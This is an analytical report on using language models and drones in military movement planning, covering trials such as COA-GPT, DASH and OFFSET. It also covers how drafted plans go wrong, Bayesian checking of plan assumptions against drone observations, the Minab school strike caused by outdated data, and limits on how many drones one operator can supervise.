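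The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where a force had to cross a river by any of four bridges and capture a place on the far side. They generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or retreating over a bridge. The best version's mean score was 3.4% below that of a human expert and higher than those of earlier AI systems, but COA-GPT's plans led to more friendly losses. The researchers suggest this is because its units kept their opening commands throughout, while the human and the earlier systems could give new ones during the game.

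The test is weaker than 50 runs per version might suggest, because the game is mostly deterministic and the variation came from only five plans. The enemy also held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol. Part of the credit for the versions with human feedback belongs to the person, whose second round of feedback told the model which unit should hold one of the bridges and how to divide most of the others. The scoring treats losing a friendly unit as cancelling out destroying an enemy one. This is a judgement much like $\lambda$, and a commander who valued the troops more highly might rank the plans differently. The terrain description gave the bridges' names and coordinates but not the weight they could carry.

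A short program with fixed rules could check some parts of such plans. It would catch two errors in the sample plan in the researchers' own instructions. The plan uses a movement command that isn't on the list of permitted commands, and it gives an aviation unit a command containing an infantry unit's number.

COA-GPT is still an experiment. The army took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Leaders there could convey their intent by drawing on a shared map, but the release gives no results.

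### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people with planning software in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and one military team built tools for each of the second and third experiments, both held in Las Vegas in 2025. DASH 2 was about matching weapons to targets. In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on broader problems, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a disabled ship.

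The DASH 2 figures come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and an interview in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The DASH 3 figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for people | 16 minutes for three options | About 19 minutes |
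| Time for software | 8 seconds for ten options | Under a minute |
| Usable plans from people | No percentage, but accuracy similar to the software's | 48% |
| Usable plans from software | 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, told The War Zone that the DASH 2 plans weren't all viable. For example, a tool might propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. The number of plans was also a problem. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, 90 would be unusable. A person who spent ten seconds checking each of the 300 would need 50 minutes.

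The 97% in DASH 3 is impressive, but it is the best tool's score, and Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores, the number of plans or who judged them. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, adds other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, with about 20 pages of new material to remember. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefing so that its software could use them.

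People would probably do better on familiar work, and the software would probably do worse with raw reports from the field. The organisers of DASH 3 also simulated weather by hand, announcing effects such as a closed airfield. The higher score in DASH 3 therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed the kind of fault Claude described.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software got each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time.

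In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), officials describe the software tested in DASH as a mixture of language models, other machine learning and a good deal of ordinary programming. The experiments show that software with well-prepared data can produce valid plans much faster than people under pressure, but not that a language model alone can do so.

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment, MASH, which combined tools from the first three DASH events, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions, but the Air Force was still analysing the data that July.

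### Results from army staffs

The most relevant evidence on plans for ground troops comes from a brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division. Three captains on its staff describe an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The brigade did not use AI to draft courses of action. The commander and his planners worked out the concept at a map. The plans officer then talked through it for 20 minutes while software transcribed his words, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order.

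The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The captains say this is considerably faster than most brigades manage, but they are judging their own unit's work and had no second brigade working on the same problem without AI for comparison.

Students at the US Army Command and General Staff College compared the usual method with AI agents on mission analysis, the step before drafting courses of action. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that 14 students using the usual method took about five hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours, or roughly 70 person-hours against four. The article rates the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied heavily on pictures.

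The tools could describe obstacles and likely enemy positions in words but couldn't draw them on a map, which is a serious shortcoming in a route plan. "Equivalent" is also an odd measure, because an AI briefing that corrected the human staff's mistake would lose marks. There was only one trial, and it is unclear who did the rating, so the time saved is more convincing than the score.

*Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, a study of cyber defence, compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 human teams that had received the same scenario and order. This is a better basis for comparison than a single staff's plan because it shows how far competent teams differ. The study concludes that AI can speed up planning considerably but still needs to work with people. The decisions were about which computer systems to defend and with what resources, so the result may not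 apply to troops moving by road.

General Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said in June 2026 that the ASGARD system had cut the planning cycle for a corps, a force of tens of thousands, from 72 hours to one hour. Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru*, which relays his speech from Business Insider, doesn't say whether the one-hour plans were as good as the old ones. Scale AI, which sells planning software, claims a smaller gain in an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but a seller's figure isn't independent evidence either.

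### How the drafts go wrong

A language model can invent facts. In the Fort Polk exercise, the brigade's tools produced wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement) and made up names for other control measures that weren't in the original order. Some travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. In the example above, routes A and B differ by only four minutes, so an error that large would make the comparison worthless. The staff should take travel times from a route search and let the language model copy them into the text.

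Other facts are real but out of date. Last month's engineer report may list a bridge that this morning's photographs show has collapsed into the river. If the model receives both, it may base its plan on the older report, particularly if the reports are undated.

Missed constraints are harder to spot because every statement in the plan can be true. Suppose one annex gives a truck's load class as 50 and another gives a bridge's as 40. The software may state both correctly in its draft but still route the truck over the bridge because it never compared them. It can miss legal limits in the same way. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and found what they call critical gaps.

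Fluent writing can also make an omission hard to notice. The staff college's AI briefing left out risk assessments because the students' instructions hadn't asked for them properly. A draft might recommend route B as "the best balance of speed and safety". That sounds reasonable, but it holds only if $\lambda$ is over 50 minutes, and the draft doesn't show the commander that there was a choice to make. False text in the inputs, whether an enemy planted it or someone copied it by mistake, can also influence the plan.

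Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in DASH 3, probably in part because the tools worked from a fixed set of data that people had checked. Using checked data should help prevent invented facts, but it does less to keep the model from overlooking a constraint. Breaking Defense (2025) points out that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the AI's output as checked. The captains don't say how many errors there were or how long they took to find.

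### Whether the time saved is worth it

Fast planning matters most to subordinate units. US Army staffs try to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to the units below them. If a move is 72 hours away, a brigade has 24 hours to produce its order and its battalions have 48 to plan. If the brigade takes 36 hours, the battalions lose 12 of theirs. Faster planning also makes it more likely that the route can still be changed if the drones find something late, before the trucks leave.

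More alternatives can be just as valuable. In another exercise, described in Small Wars Journal, two groups of officer-students used AI to play out their courses of action and completed nine turns in under three hours. Parallel teams without AI completed at most two. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen if the main force broke through half an hour early. This seems one of the safest uses, because a bad question wastes a minute but doesn't put a false fact into the order.

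However, the alternatives have to be truly different. Suppose any given bridge has a 20% chance of being down. Three plans that all use the same bridge have a 20% chance of failing together. If they use three different bridges, and the bridges fail independently, that chance falls to 0.8%. A language model can easily write three plans with different names and the same weak point, so the staff should compare the routes before treating the plans as separate options.

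The strongest argument against letting a model draft the plan is that officers learn the problem by planning. A commander who has traced each road on the map and argued over where to put the reserve will probably find it easier to adapt when a culvert collapses. The captains from Fort Polk say that planning depends on imagination, a feel for the terrain and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. Small Wars Journal acknowledges that junior officers could lose skills if models do the hard thinking for them, and that a coherent text may hide disagreements a human staff would have raised. It answers that officers can spend the time they save on harder questions. That may be right, but a staff under pressure could just as easily spend it on the next order.

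The captains also warn that AI models running on distant servers may not be usable in a war. The brigade's AI worked in a connected, unclassified training environment. They recommend that staffs find out which tools still work with poor communications and practise planning without the rest. A route search depends less on communications because it can run on a laptop with a stored map, but it still needs the drones' latest findings on which bridges are standing.

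## How a proposed plan is checked against what the drones see

A movement plan depends on assumptions about the ground, such as that a bridge is intact or a wood is empty, and some of them may be wrong by the time the troops arrive. To check the plan, the staff compare each assumption with recent drone observations and decide what to do if they don't match.

In a new example, unrelated to the cost-map routes, planning software proposes that a supply convoy use route A, which crosses a river by a bridge. The trip takes 40 minutes if the bridge is passable and 100 minutes if the convoy has to turn round and find another way. Route B avoids the river and always takes 60 minutes. The staff estimate an 80% chance that the bridge is passable, based on old reports and news of recent fighting.

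### From the plan's assumptions to a decision

The check has four steps:

1. List the facts that the plan assumes, with the place and time at which each has to be true. "The bridge is passable" becomes "these trucks can cross this bridge between 14:20 and 14:40".
2. Assign to each fact an observation that could show it to be false.
3. Compare the observation with the fact in place, time and confidence.
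4. Accept the fact, look again, replan, or refer the question to a person.

For the convoy, the list might begin like this. The lifetimes are only illustrative.

| Fact the plan assumes | Observation that could disprove it | How long the finding lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge deck is complete | Pictures from above and from the side | Hours, if there is fighting nearby |
| The bridge can carry the trucks | None from a drone, so an engineer has to judge | Until a flood, an explosion or heavy use |
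| Nothing blocks the road to the bridge | Pictures of the whole road | Hours |
| Nobody is waiting in the wood beside it | Pictures from several angles, with a heat camera | Minutes |
| The slope is below 7% | Elevation model | Years, unless the ground slips |

The first step is probably the hardest, because a fact that nobody lists won't be checked. The staff can find some hidden assumptions by asking what would make each part of the plan fail. A language model could help, as one did at Fort Polk when the brigade's executive officer had it write awkward questions about the plan.

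In the third step, place means that the finding must belong to the right object. If the software can locate a crater only to within 30 m, the crater may be on the bridge or on the bank. Time means that the picture must be recent enough, since one taken at 09:00 can't show damage from an explosion at 11:00. Confidence depends on how often the detector is right on similar ground. The recognition model's score doesn't measure this, because a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that nine out of ten such findings are correct.

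### What one look at the bridge is worth as evidence

Suppose the drones carry a detector that flags 90% of impassable bridges and, by mistake, 10% of passable ones. Out of 1,000 bridges like this one, 200 would be impassable, and the detector would flag 180 of them. It would also flag 80 of the 800 passable ones. So 180 of 260 alarms would be right:

$$P(\text{damaged} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.20}{0.90 \times 0.20 + 0.10 \times 0.80} = 0.692$$

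The other 740 bridges would raise no alarm, and 720 of those would be passable. A look without an alarm therefore raises the chance that the bridge is passable from 0.80 to 0.973.

This is Bayes' rule, and it's easier to apply repeatedly with odds. The odds of damage start at 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. An alarm is nine times as likely at a damaged bridge as at an intact one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by nine. One alarm raises them to 2.25, which is the probability of 0.692 above, and a second raises them to 20.25, a probability of 0.953. An independent look without an alarm divides the odds by nine. If one drone raises an alarm and another independent look finds nothing, the probability of damage returns to 20%.

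The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. In a quiet area where 98% of bridges are passable, one alarm would make damage only 16% likely. The staff should therefore write down where their 80% estimate came from and check whether using 70% or 90% would change the decision.

The detector's error rates need the same care. One of the mine detectors described earlier found 85% of mines on familiar ground and 40% on unfamiliar ground. If the bridge detector's detection rate also fell to 40% and its false alarm rate stayed at 10%, a look without an alarm would raise the chance that the bridge is passable to only 0.857.

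### When a second look adds little

The figure of 0.953 after two alarms is correct only if the errors in the two looks are independent. If a shadow across the deck resembles a hole, the same model will probably raise the same false alarm when it examines another picture taken from the same angle a minute later.

Suppose a share $c$ of second looks repeats the result of the first, while the rest are independent. After one alarm, the chance of another is then $c + 0.9(1-c)$ if the bridge is damaged and $c + 0.1(1-c)$ if it is intact.

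| Share of second looks that repeat the first | Chance of damage after two alarms | Chance that the bridge is passable after two looks with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 98.4% |
| 80% | 72.9% | 97.7% |
| 100% | 69.2% | 97.3% |

Nobody will know $c$ exactly, but the staff can lower it by changing something from one look to the next. A view along the side of the bridge would show that the shadow is only a shadow. A heat camera, another recognition model or a soldier with binoculars would also help, because each has different weaknesses.

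A check that reuses the map or model behind a plan can't test whether that map or model is accurate. If the route search chose route A because a map shows the bridge standing, and the checking software looks up the bridge in the same map, the two will agree whether or not the bridge exists. Their agreement therefore doesn't change the odds that the bridge exists, though the check can still catch copying errors.

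Asking the language model that drafted the plan to review it helps only if the model receives new information. Given a new drone picture, it may notice that the deck is missing, but if it misread the same kind of picture when drafting the plan, it will probably misread this one too. If the plan and the check rely on the same image or record, the staff should count them as one piece of evidence.

Losing contact with a drone is not evidence that the bridge is passable or damaged, and a lack of reports from a road is not evidence that the road is clear. If drones lose contact equally often at damaged and intact bridges, the chance that the bridge is passable stays at 0.80, but software that recorded the missing report as "no alarm" would raise it to 0.973.

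### How much delay a look is worth

Sending a drone to look helps only if what it finds could change the decision. Without that look, route A takes $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 100 = 52$ minutes on average, less than route B's 60. Route A remains the better choice as long as the bridge has more than a two-thirds chance of being passable.

With a perfect look, the convoy would take route A when the bridge is passable and route B when it isn't, for an average of $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 60 = 44$ minutes. That saves 8 minutes, so the look is worthwhile if it delays the force by less than that.

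The real detector makes mistakes. In 72% of cases the bridge is passable and there is no alarm, and the trip takes 40 minutes. In 2% the detector misses the damage, and the trip takes 100. In the other 26% it raises an alarm, and the convoy takes route B. The average is

$$0.72 \times 40 + 0.02 \times 100 + 0.26 \times 60 = 46.4$$

minutes, so this look is worth a delay of up to 5.6 minutes.

The same calculation shows when a second look is useful. If the first look raises no alarm, a second one saves no travel time, because even an alarm would only bring the chance of damage back to 20%, and the convoy would still take route A. If the first look raises an alarm, the convoy's best choice is route B, but there is a 35% chance that an independent second look would find nothing. The convoy could then go back to route A and save 8 minutes on average. The expected saving from the second look is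 therefore about 2.8 minutes, or 1.4 minutes if half of all second looks just repeat the first result.

Travel time doesn't account for the danger of stopping at a broken bridge where an enemy may be watching. Suppose the commander counts that danger as another 60 minutes, so a blocked route A counts as 160 minutes. Without checking the bridge, the convoy should now take route B, and the imperfect detector becomes worth 12.4 minutes instead of 5.6. Checking causes no delay if the drone flies while the troops are still loading their trucks, but it may use up a battery that another task needs or show an enemy which bridge the force cares about.

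If the drones can't check everything in time, the staff can make this estimate for each fact on the list and start with the checks that gain the most per minute of flying. Some facts won't need checking. For example, if route B took 100 minutes, the convoy would have no reason to check the bridge for travel time alone, because route A would be no slower than route B even with the bridge down.

### Drones that scout for ground vehicles

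Robotics researchers have worked on this problem for over 20 years, mostly with a ground robot in place of the convoy. *Integrated Air/Ground Vehicle System for Semi-Autonomous Off-Road Navigation* (Stentz, Kelly and colleagues, 2002) describes an early prototype that paired a ground vehicle with a scout aircraft called the Flying Eye. The ground vehicle carried its own sensors to confirm, from a very different angle, hazards that the aircraft had seen. *Use of cooperative unmanned air and ground vehicles for detection and disposal* (2005) describes a system for finding and removing mines, in which a model helicopter with stereo cameras, satellite positioning and a digital compass extended what a group of ground robots could sense.

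Later research examined how much a drone should survey before the ground robot moves. Delmerico, Müggler and colleagues (2017), in *Active autonomous aerial exploration for ground robot path planning*, objected that earlier systems explored everything first, which wastes time in a rescue. Their drone chose where to look according to what would help the ground robot find a path. *Robotic Coverage for Continuous Mapping Ahead of a Moving Vehicle* (2019) considers a ground vehicle that keeps moving while a drone maps the route ahead, so the drone must map fast enough to stay in front. Rockenbauer, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Mars*, apply the idea to planetary rovers, where a scouting drone could reduce wear on wheels that nobody can repair.

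A drone can also choose for itself where to look again. In one field test of the planner in *IA-TIGRIS* (2025), a six-rotor drone searched parking lots in a simulated task of locating cars. The researchers had marked three places as more uncertain than the rest, and the planned flight returned to them repeatedly. Returning is sensible, but by the argument above, the later passes help less if they show the same view.

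#### A golf cart behind a scout

*GLIDE* (Farrell, Li and Christensen, 2025), a search-and-rescue project at the University of California San Diego, provides the clearest hardware comparison. One drone located a victim. Another flew 15 m above the ground and about 15 m ahead of a self-driving golf cart along its planned path, marking obstacles on the cart's map. The cart then searched for a new route with the A* search algorithm. The researchers used parked vehicles and other objects to build a U-shaped dead end and a straight barrier, and made ten runs for each combination of obstacle and map.

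| What the cart could use | Success, U-shape | Success, straight barrier | Mean distance, U-shape | Mean distance, straight barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own laser scanner, 10 m by 10 m window | 20% | 60% | 118 m | 146 m |
| The scout's map | 100% | 100% | 106 m | 109 m |
| A true map of the site | 100% | 100% | 102 m | 88 m |

Without the scout, the cart tended to drive into the dead end and get stuck, because it couldn't see the whole shape from inside. The researchers were surprised that the scout did relatively worse at the simpler barrier, where the cart drove 24% farther than with a true map. They suspect the scout spent less time over it and so mapped it less completely. In simulation, with 40 trials per setting and perfect detection, the cart succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with the scout and 65% to 75% without.

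The difference is convincing even with few runs, but the true success rate could be below 100%. A system that succeeds 75% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about 6% of the time. The cart without a scout was also a weak baseline, because a human driver sees much farther than the edge of a 10 m window.

Farrell and colleagues added an obstacle to the map only after three detections within 1 m of one another, and discarded pictures taken while the drone was tilted more than 15 degrees. Requiring three detections filters out random errors well, but a shadow that looks like a wall in every picture can still end up on the map, because the same drone and model make all three detections.

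#### Asking for a look only when it could change the route

Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, come closest to calculating how useful a drone picture would be before requesting one. Their ground vehicle's software continually evaluates 128 possible movements over the next four seconds and scores how many would make progress without hitting anything. If the score stays below 0.20 for two seconds, the software recalculates it as if the uncertain ground ahead were clear, and then as if it were blocked. It requests a drone picture only if one of those answers would improve the score enough, so uncertain ground that doesn't affect the vehicle's movement doesn't trigger a request.

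The method values a look by its best possible result rather than its average result. After one alarm at the bridge, it would count the full 20 minutes the convoy saves if the bridge is passable, without multiplying by the 31% chance that it is. Some of the looks it triggers will therefore not be worth the time.

The researchers compared four policies on simulated routes of 99, 224 and 563 m, with 180 trials of each policy. The times are means over the trials that reached the goal.

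| Policy | Trials that reached the goal | Drone flight time | Total mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drone | 167 | None | 354 s |
| Drone on request | 178 | 32 s | 323 s |
| Drone maps throughout the drive | 179 | 256 s | 256 s |
| Drone surveys the whole route first | 180 | 128 s | 384 s |

In matched trials, surveying everything with the drone first was 10.9% slower than using no drone, while having the vehicle request drone support was 10.4% faster. Continuous mapping during the drive was fastest, but it kept the drone in the air for the whole mission, about eight times as long as the requests did. Each second of flight saved 2.94 seconds of driving with requests and 0.47 seconds with continuous mapping.

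The results for separate routes fit the bridge example. A full survey saves time when wrong turns are likely and cause long delays. On the 224 m route, a full survey lengthened the mission from 235 to 277 seconds. On the 563 m route, where the vehicle without a drone often got stuck, a full survey shortened the mission from 782 to 745 seconds. The benefit on the hardest route is probably larger, because the average for the vehicle without a drone leaves out its 12 failures in 60 trials.

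These simulations gave the vehicle a true aerial map whenever it requested one, so they measure the benefit of almost perfect aerial information. In a field test with about 2 km of driving in total, a large model car requested eight maps and received six, and it could continue after each of the six. The other two requests failed because of network problems. The runs without a drone needed ten manual interventions, but there were too few runs to give a reliable rate with or without the drone.

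#### Waiting until the risk is low enough

Pilipovsky (2026), in *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams*, uses a stricter rule in a simulation for the defence company RTX. Ground vehicles may move only when the chance of any threat along the rest of their route is below 5%. The calculation includes threats that the drones have never detected, because a camera can miss something in its view. The chance that the route is clear is

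$$P_{\text{clear}} = e^{-\Lambda}\prod_j (1 - r_j q_j)$$

where $\Lambda$ is the expected number of undetected threats near the route, $r_j$ is the chance that a suspected threat $j$ is real, and $q_j$ is the chance that it's near the route if so. Each look lowers $\Lambda$ for the ground it covers without making it zero. If $\Lambda$ is 0.03, and there is one suspected threat with an $r$ of 0.5 and a $q$ of 0.04, the risk is 4.9% and the vehicle may go.

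In one comparison, a planner that avoided only the most likely position of a known threat chose a route with a 38% risk. The risk fell to 7.3% when the planner avoided the whole area where that threat might be, and to 3.6% when it also accounted for undetected threats.

In the simulated mission, three drones searched ahead of one vehicle. An early false detection raised the estimated risk but did not change the route, because the software replans only when a threat is at least 80% certain and likely enough to affect the route. After a threat was confirmed at 3 seconds, the software changed the route. The vehicle waited 31 seconds and then drove for 10 seconds. With two vehicles, the software replanned three times and the wait grew to 57.6 seconds.

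A fixed limit on risk makes more sense when an encounter could kill someone than when only travel time matters, because meeting the limit can mean waiting three times as long as the drive itself. The commander still has to choose the 5% limit, much as they had to choose how many minutes a given risk should count for. The mission times exclude computing time, and in a separate test the software took about four minutes to plan ten seconds of flight for eight drones. Pilipovsky simulated stationary threats and reports single missions, so the study shows how the rule works but not how often it would keep a convoy safe.

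### A proposal for soldiers to validate obstacles from a distance

*Successful Large-Scale Combat Operations Require Artificially Intelligent Breaching Munitions* (Carvelli, 2026), a proposal published by the U.S. Army War College in March 2026, includes a human check in a similar sequence. A swarm of drones would fly over enemy-held ground and collect data on obstacles, and software would identify each obstacle and record its position. The commander would then plan where to open lanes, and small ground robots carrying explosives would clear those lanes. Soldiers would validate and redirect the process throughout without going to the obstacles themselves.

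Carvelli, a US Army lieutenant colonel, writes that these munitions "do not exist yet", so there are no results for the whole sequence. The first step, detecting mines, is the most advanced. The West Point cadets Garcia describes are working on it with drones, and Carvelli cites a university test in which a model detected Russian mines with 91.8% accuracy on sand, grass and rubble. He notes that the researchers constructed the environments, used only one type of mine and worked in peacetime.

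The calculation in the bridge example requires more than the model's accuracy. Suppose the model flags 91.8% of mines and wrongly flags 8.2% of harmless patches, and that one patch in a hundred contains a mine. Only about 10% of its alarms would be real. A breaching force might accept that, since clearing a harmless patch wastes a robot but missing a mine may destroy a vehicle. A convoy choosing a road would face false alarms on nearly every route.

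The proposal doesn't specify what the soldiers would compare each finding with. If they see only the picture the model has marked, they can reject an obvious mistake, but they can't see a mine that the picture doesn't show. For an independent check, they would need another angle or sensor, which a ground vehicle might provide. According to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (2026), in April 2026 army researchers demonstrated a prototype set of sensors and AI software for finding explosive hazards, and they have fitted it to several ground vehicles and robots.

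Carvelli wants the army to distinguish between causes of failure, such as a poor sensor, a faulty algorithm or bad training data, and to validate the recognition models before combat. He also suggests that people could later move from being in the loop to being on the loop if the software proves able to stay within ethical limits. That move would remove the pause in which a soldier could ask for another look.

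### Why every finding needs an expiry time

Even a correct finding becomes less reliable with age. If a passable bridge has a constant rate $r$ of becoming impassable, and nobody repairs it, the chance that it's still passable after $t$ hours is

$$p(t) = p_0\,e^{-rt}$$

After a look without an alarm, $p_0$ is 0.973. Route A remains the better choice until the chance falls to two thirds, which takes about 19 hours if $r$ is 2% an hour and under four hours if it's 10%. A commander who wants at least a 90% chance would have to look again after about four hours at the lower rate and 47 minutes at the higher rate.

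A finding about the bridge has to be valid when the convoy reaches it, not just when the convoy sets off. If a drone looks at noon and the trucks arrive at 14:30, the chance that the finding is still correct, falling by 10% an hour, is down to 0.76. Some events should end a finding early, such as a report of shelling near the bridge or a sudden rise in the river. After a finding expires, the map should show the bridge as unchecked instead of keeping its old colour.

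The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the most serious recent case of a military error caused by outdated data. American records still described the site as a military facility. The error occurred in target selection rather than route reconnaissance, but the same kind of check failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the strike killed an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

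People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told the newspaper that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019. But the analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting software contained alerts to recheck old information, and that commanders ignored them to move quickly. Much of the data for the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which is reasonable if fixed sites are not attacked until their data is updated too, but the attack began before the analysts had finished.

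Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some staff also relied too heavily on Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify old or conflicting information. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. A system can't independently check a plan if both rely on the same outdated record.

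These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon hadn't released its findings when the accounts appeared. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was to blame. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which credits the Washington Post, gives a similar explanation: old data, old satellite images and too much reliance on AI-assisted targeting.

A fresh observation could well have exposed the error. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the military compound. Images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings. A picture from the days before the attack would probably have shown much the same, giving anyone who checked it against the claim that this was a military building a strong reason to stop. A mistake could do so much harm that even a slow check would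 have been worth the delay.

A new picture had to reach the record the planners were using and cast doubt on the specific claim that the building was military. If it had gone into a separate system, as the analyst's remark did in 2019, it might have changed nothing. The expiry warning also had to do more than appear on a screen. If the system blocks the "accept" option for an expired finding until someone supplies a new observation or takes the question to the commander, hurried staff can't simply carry on with the old finding.

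## What one operator can supervise and check

Someone has to spend time on each repeat look, expired finding and rejected plan. In a small unit that person may be the operator, who then has to both direct the drones and judge what they report. A single command can send ten drones to search a wood, but if each of them reports a possible vehicle, the operator has to make ten judgements. Researchers have tested how many drones a person can direct far more often than how many findings a person can judge.

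### How many drones one person can direct

Researchers often use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one operator can supervise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a drone can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it, including working out what it is doing.

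$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

With a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, one operator can supervise seven drones. After dealing with one drone, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other six and returns to the first just as its 90 seconds run out.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets on inspection tasks, applied this kind of formula to times measured in three pilot studies. Taking manual control of a drone took about 38 seconds, changing its route about 51, and relaunching it after charging only five. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and half of those interactions were relaunches. By these figures, the average interaction lasted between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about nine to twelve drones.

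The formula assumes that the drones take turns, but real drones need help at irregular times. If the averages are still 90 and 15 seconds but both times vary randomly (exponentially), a standard queueing calculation shows that an operator with seven drones is busy 81% of the time and that a drone waits an average of 24 seconds for help. With four drones, the average wait is about eight seconds. A 24-second wait is acceptable for a drone that can hover until it gets a new search area, but too long for one drifting towards a power line.

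*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposes letting robots decide whether a problem is worth interrupting the operator. This shortens the queue, but a robot may try to solve a problem alone and fail. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which covers work on robot arms, estimates that ten robots handling test tubes would take up 31% of one operator's time on average, but notes that this does not limit how many alerts can arrive at once.

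Fan-out also varies with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early tests in which people assigned goals to simulated robots during a search. Beyond about eight robots, each extra one helped less, and the researchers expected that number to depend heavily on the task. Taranta and colleagues cite a range of eight to twelve drones from earlier work, but only a few if the software can't plan routes and avoid obstacles.

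An operator can exceed these numbers by commanding drones in groups. If one 15-second command sets ten drones to work, each drone takes only 1.5 seconds of the operator's time, and the formula gives a fan-out of 61. This depends on the software dividing the task sensibly; otherwise the operator has to handle the drones one at a time again.

### The OFFSET exercise of November 2021

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested group commands on real robots. Two teams brought swarms to its final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the people directing one of the swarms, which often had over 100 ground and air robots, including simulated ones.

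One person at a time directed these robots from inside a building, wearing a virtual-reality headset and without a direct view of the swarm. The team called this person the swarm commander, though the job was mostly an operator's. A typical mission went like this:

1. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in several phases and could test it in simulation.
2. The swarm commander started a phase, and the robots set out to search the town.
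3. To follow up a discovery, the swarm commander picked a ready-made tactic, such as surveying a building. The software could then choose suitable robots nearby.
4. The robots planned their own routes and tried to resolve blockages by themselves. Drones flew back when their batteries ran low, and people on the ground changed the batteries.

Sensors recorded the swarm commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these data to estimate workload on a scale that counted 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates showed overload. That is 3.1%, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The paper reports 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the normal estimates alone.

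The overload came in bursts. On the day important visitors watched, the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. After the visitors left, the share fell to 5%. Stress probably caused some of the early peak, because it raises the heart rate and the software can misclassify it as physical work.

The longest burst, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the swarm commander was trying to get 30 simulated vehicles to respond. One of the swarm commanders also said they felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. At another point, the vehicle positions on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," the swarm commander said. An army that bases its staffing on a day when everything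 works will probably have too few people when the links fail.

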